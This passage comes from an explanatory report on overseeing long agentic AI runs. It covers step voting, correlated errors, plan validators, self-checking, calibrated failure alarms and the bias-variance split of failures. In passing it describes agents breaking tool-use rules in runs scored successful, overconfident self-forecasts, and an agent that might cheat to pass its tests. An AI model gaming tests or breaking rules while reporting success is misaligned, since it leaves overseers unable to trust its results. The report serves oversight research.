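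rounded up to a whole number. This grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, each extra vote of lead makes jobs about a thousand times as long feasible. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run.

| Error rate of one answer | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 11 |

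Requiring a lead of two votes on each move would have given about a 35% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, while requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The answers nearly always agree, so reaching a lead of three takes only slightly more than three valid answers per move on average.

The method works best with one step per call. If a call covers many steps, few answers are right throughout, so the system needs far more answers before enough of them match. At a 1% error rate per step, a 500-step answer is entirely right less than 1% of the time.

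### When voting works

Someone has to know how to divide the task into steps before the model can vote on them. In Tower of Hanoi, a single move is the obvious step, and the prompt supplied the method for choosing it. Most work has no obvious division, and voting on the steps can't fix a bad one. In a small follow-up, Meyerson and colleagues had the model divide multiplication problems itself and vote on how to divide them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication is easier to divide than most work.

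The steps must also be small enough that the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its chance of getting the step right to 23%. The hard moves in Checker Jumping, where o4-mini kept repeating its mistakes, are close to this case.

Finally, separate calls must not tend to make the same errors. In a trial of two runs on 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong both times. But over the full million moves, the first two answers were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors. Answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were another bad sign, since about one in ten was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand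 shorter answers.

One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the sample wrong answers, the model treated disk 14, the first in one peg's list, as the top disk instead of disk 2. Fresh calls repeated this mistake because they all received the same prompt. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make such errors less likely to recur.

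*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors weaken a vote. If ρ is the correlation between the voters' being right, three voters are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three voters are worth only one and a half. In the paper's experiments, language models that debated a question became more correlated, and the most consistent effect was that they agreed more on wrong answers. An overseer should therefore collect the votes before the models see one another's answers.

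### What an imperfect check leaves behind

A checker that misses a share *m* of the errors has the same effect as an agent that repairs only some of its own mistakes. If the agent corrects whatever the checker finds, an error rate of *λ* per step falls to *mλ*. For an agent with a 0.1% error rate, this gives:

| Errors the checker misses | Errors left per step | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
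|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | 0.1% | 37% |
| Half | 0.05% | 61% |
| One in five | 0.02% | 82% |
| One in twenty | 0.005% | 95% |
| One in a hundred | 0.001% | 99% |

A second checker that also misses one error in five would reduce the share of undetected errors to one in 25, but only if the two checkers' misses are independent. If both miss the same errors, the second would catch nothing new.

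### Separate checkers and self-checks

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati proposes a framework called LLM-Modulo. A language model uses its general knowledge to suggest plans, and separate programs check them. The checkers must be *sound*, meaning they never approve a plan that is invalid under the description they were given, so the guarantee comes from them and not from the model.

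The standard checker for formal planning problems is a program called VAL. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains that VAL tests whether each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken, then whether the final state satisfies the goal.

Alternatively, the model can check its own plan and try again if it finds a fault. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, from Google DeepMind, compares the two approaches using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. It also quotes earlier results by Stechly and colleagues with GPT-4. In the disguised version of Blocksworld, misleading or meaningless words replace the usual names.

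| Test | Model | First attempt | With self-checks | With a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 86% | 92% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | GPT-4 | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22% | 35% | 37% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 80% | 93% |
| Harder delivery problems | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 33% | 39% |

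Self-checking can work, and Stechly's results no longer justify dismissing it. Much of the gain came from the instructions. With a prompt that included the rules and instructions to test each action's preconditions and write down the resulting state, Gemini's success rate on problems with 3 to 7 blocks rose from 55.7% to 79.5%. With a prompt that only requested a careful step-by-step evaluation, it rose from 56.1% to 57.5%. A good self-check is therefore close to what VAL does, except that the model tests the preconditions and tracks the state itself.

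When the model checked plans, its most common mistake was approving a wrong one, and it rarely rejected a right one. An overseer who sees only the final verdict of "correct" would not know how often the model approved wrong plans.

These plans were also short. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) studies whether transformers can learn to check long plans from short examples. It proves that they can for some restricted kinds of planning problem, including those in which actions never undo a fact, but gives theoretical reasons to doubt that they can for standard planning in general. So if a model reliably checks its own 10-step plans, that is weak evidence that it can check 100-step plans.

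A separate checker is most useful when the agent doesn't check the current state before it acts. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on plans of 2 to 30 actions and found that ignoring preconditions was the most common failure. Agents that could inspect the current state often acted without doing so. The most expensive prompting strategies cost 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. The paper advises designers to use a validator that blocks impossible actions.

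Much ordinary work has no such validator. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), existing verification methods can handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions in limited settings such as household robotics, but not the 50 to 500 or more actions of open-ended software or web tasks. Overseers of these tasks have to rely on partial checks, such as running a test suite or comparing the agent's notes with the actual files.

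Wang and colleagues conclude from their 95 failed runs that the most useful controls would have been to settle the task's requirements at the start, look for evidence the agent had ignored, and compare its beliefs with its surroundings. Saving checkpoints would have helped in few of the runs, since a checkpoint saved after a fault also contains the fault.

### Plans that pass every local check

The goal of the Blocksworld puzzle in the first section is to get the orange block on top of the red one. Suppose a planner unstacks yellow from orange, puts yellow down, picks up orange and stacks it on yellow. All four actions are legal, so a checker that tests only preconditions will approve them, but the plan misses the goal. A legal action can also make the goal unreachable, as when an agent spends money it needs for a later purchase. To catch this before it happens, a checker has to examine the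 rest of the plan.

*SAGE* (2026) tested a checker that blocks actions whose preconditions don't hold. In a household simulator, 71% of steps succeeded with the checker, compared with 60% for planners without it. It tied with the other methods on a separate measure of whether plans covered the whole goal, but that measure couldn't separate them well because every strong method already solved 52% of the problems.

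*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) offers better evidence by comparing plans written by language models with plans found by a search program. On tasks where the models' plans had always passed validation, the search program still scored 9.8 points higher. For tasks with interdependent steps, the paper attributes much of the gap to valid plans that made unnecessary changes or made changes in the wrong order. These tasks were not a random sample, so the gap may be larger or smaller on other tasks.

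An overseer who cares how an agent reaches a result has to check the steps as well as the result, because an agent can break rules during a run that still ends successfully. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 265 simulated customer-service runs that a benchmark had scored as successful. In 21 of them, the agent had broken at least one of five rules about how to use its tools.

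### Signs that a run is going wrong

Nobody can check everything, so it would help to know which runs to look at, and the agent's behaviour gives some signs. The models in Apple's study wrote less reasoning near the point of collapse, but in the million-step experiment the unusually long answers went wrong, so no single rule about length will work. In Song and Cai's puzzle, the record of the situation was wrong two steps before the first invalid action, but detecting this requires access to the true state. Mittal found that 21% of runs contained an action the software couldn't read, more often on longer tasks. Unreadable actions are easy to detect, but many other errors leave the later steps looking normal.

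Researchers usually measure a warning sign by its AUROC, which is the chance that the sign gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a score of 1 is perfect.

The agent's own forecast of success would be the easiest sign to check, but all ten models that Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* were overconfident. The models gave a forecast after every tool call on 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, mainly because their confidence slowly rose even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

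In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used newer models and 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model forecast whether the first would succeed. It made these forecasts before the work began, during it, and after seeing the finished code, but it could never run the tests.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC when told to find bugs |
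|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished code didn't improve the forecasts. If anything, they were slightly worse, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Asking the model to look for bugs made its forecasts less overconfident. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, confidence fell about equally for good and bad code, so the forecasts were no better at distinguishing the two.

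Claude's confidence also fell during the work, to an average forecast of 17% three-quarters of the way through. It fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so an overseer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many runs that were going to succeed.

In web research tasks, forecasts were far better at the end than earlier on. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five openly available models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities averaged above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

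Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to the agents' changes of direction while searching. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent soon abandons that line. Confidence predicted the outcome better after the last change.

The final forecasts in the two studies may differ because the tasks differ. A research agent can often confirm that a web page matches every clue in the question, while Kaddour's forecasters had to judge code they couldn't run. Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the end of a run and starting again if confidence is low. That suits research, where a failed attempt only wastes time, but the end of a run is too late to step in if an agent has been changing files or sending messages.

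Disagreement between repeated runs was about as informative. For two of the models, Li and colleagues compared the answers from eight runs of each question. On the web-search questions, one run's final confidence was more informative than any measure of disagreement. On a set of expert-level questions, the best measure of disagreement was more informative than final confidence. For one of the models, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for confidence. But these measures need eight finished runs, so they can't give an early warning.

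### Training an alarm

Developers can train a model to predict its own success more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, for stating a confidence close to the eventual outcome. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12, and it succeeded as often as before.

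The model had mostly learned to predict, from the first step, which tasks it tends to fail. It was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a forecast helps an overseer decide whether to assign a task, but not when to step in.

In Hathidara's recorded runs, a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output predicted failure better than the trained confidence score in two of three environments. Runs that go on unusually long are often failing, so an overseer should check that a more elaborate alarm predicts failure better than run length alone.

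PrefixGuard is a separate alarm that learns from records of finished runs. When Huang and colleagues set it to go off in about 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. In one 20-step failure, it went off at step 13. Some simpler detectors caught as many failures, but not until just before the runs ended. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged a sample of the runs without training for the task, did far worse than PrefixGuard.

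### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of an agent's stretches of work contain a failure, and an alarm goes off in 90% of those and 5% of the rest. In 10,000 stretches, the alarm goes off in 90 of the 100 that contain a failure and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

| Stretches that fail | Real alarms, 5% false-alarm rate | Real alarms, 0.5% false-alarm rate |
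|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

The alarm has the same detection and false-alarm rates in the top and bottom rows, but the agent in the bottom row fails less often, so a larger share of its alarms are false. Agents fail often on benchmarks, so published results can make an alarm look more trustworthy than it would be on an agent that rarely fails. When an alarm with 90% detection and a 10% false-alarm rate goes off, it is right 75% of the time if a quarter of runs fail, but only about 8% of the time if one run in a hundred fails.

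False alarms also add up over a long job. If an alarm checks 20 stretches of a job, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a faultless job has a 64% chance of triggering it at least once. An overseer who stops the job at every alarm would stop most faultless jobs of this length.

An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be worth having if people use it only to choose what to review. In the example, reviewing the 585 flagged stretches instead of all 10,000 finds 90% of the failures with 6% of the work. But as with approval requests, reviewers may stop looking carefully when six out of seven alarms are false. A second automatic check on the flagged stretches would remove some of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 77% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the two checks together would miss 19% of failures instead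 of 10%.

### Erratic and consistent failures

Whether voting and repeated runs help depends on whether an agent fails differently each time or in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January study with authors from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, set out to measure this. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats the task, and variance is the part that changes. Variance's share of the total error is called *incoherence*.

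Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice science and general knowledge, software tasks, and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. For software tasks, they recorded which tests the code passed. If the model passes a given test with probability *q*, the error on that test is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)², and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so variance's share of the error is *q*. Over many tests, incoherence is the chance that a failed test, picked at random, would pass in a fresh run.

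Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Questions that take longer tend to be harder, which could explain this. But even among answers to the same question, the longer half were less consistent than the shorter half, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were about as incoherent or more so, but that trend was noisy.

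Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements are useful but support that conclusion only weakly, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if squared bias falls from 80 to 5 and variance from 20 to 15, incoherence rises from 20% to 75%.

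The study also measures whether an agent's outcomes are consistent, not whether its goals are. An agent with the constant goal of passing its tests by any means might cheat differently each time and so look incoherent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their tasks had clear, well-chosen targets. They expect consistent errors to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

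Consistent failures are also common in ordinary software work. In METR's data, a GPT-5 agent failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. An agent that fails this way may have the right goal and simply lack a skill, but running the task again won't fix the failure.

When failures are erratic, an overseer can compare several attempts. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32 and found that variance was inversely proportional to group size. An agent can't take back a message it has sent, so the overseer has to compare proposed actions before any of them takes effect.

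The averaging left bias unchanged. More votes make a consistent error look more certain, so the checker needs something the agent lacks, such as a formal rule, a test of the result, or a person who knows what the job is for. A model from another company may not be different enough. When Kaddour's three models forecast success or failure before the work began, they all agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those forecasts were right. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right about 38% of those.

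An overseer can find out which kind of failure a job has by rerunning it several times from the same starting point. If some runs succeed, voting or a retry will probably help. If every run fails in the same way, the overseer has to change the instructions or tools, or give the job to someone else.
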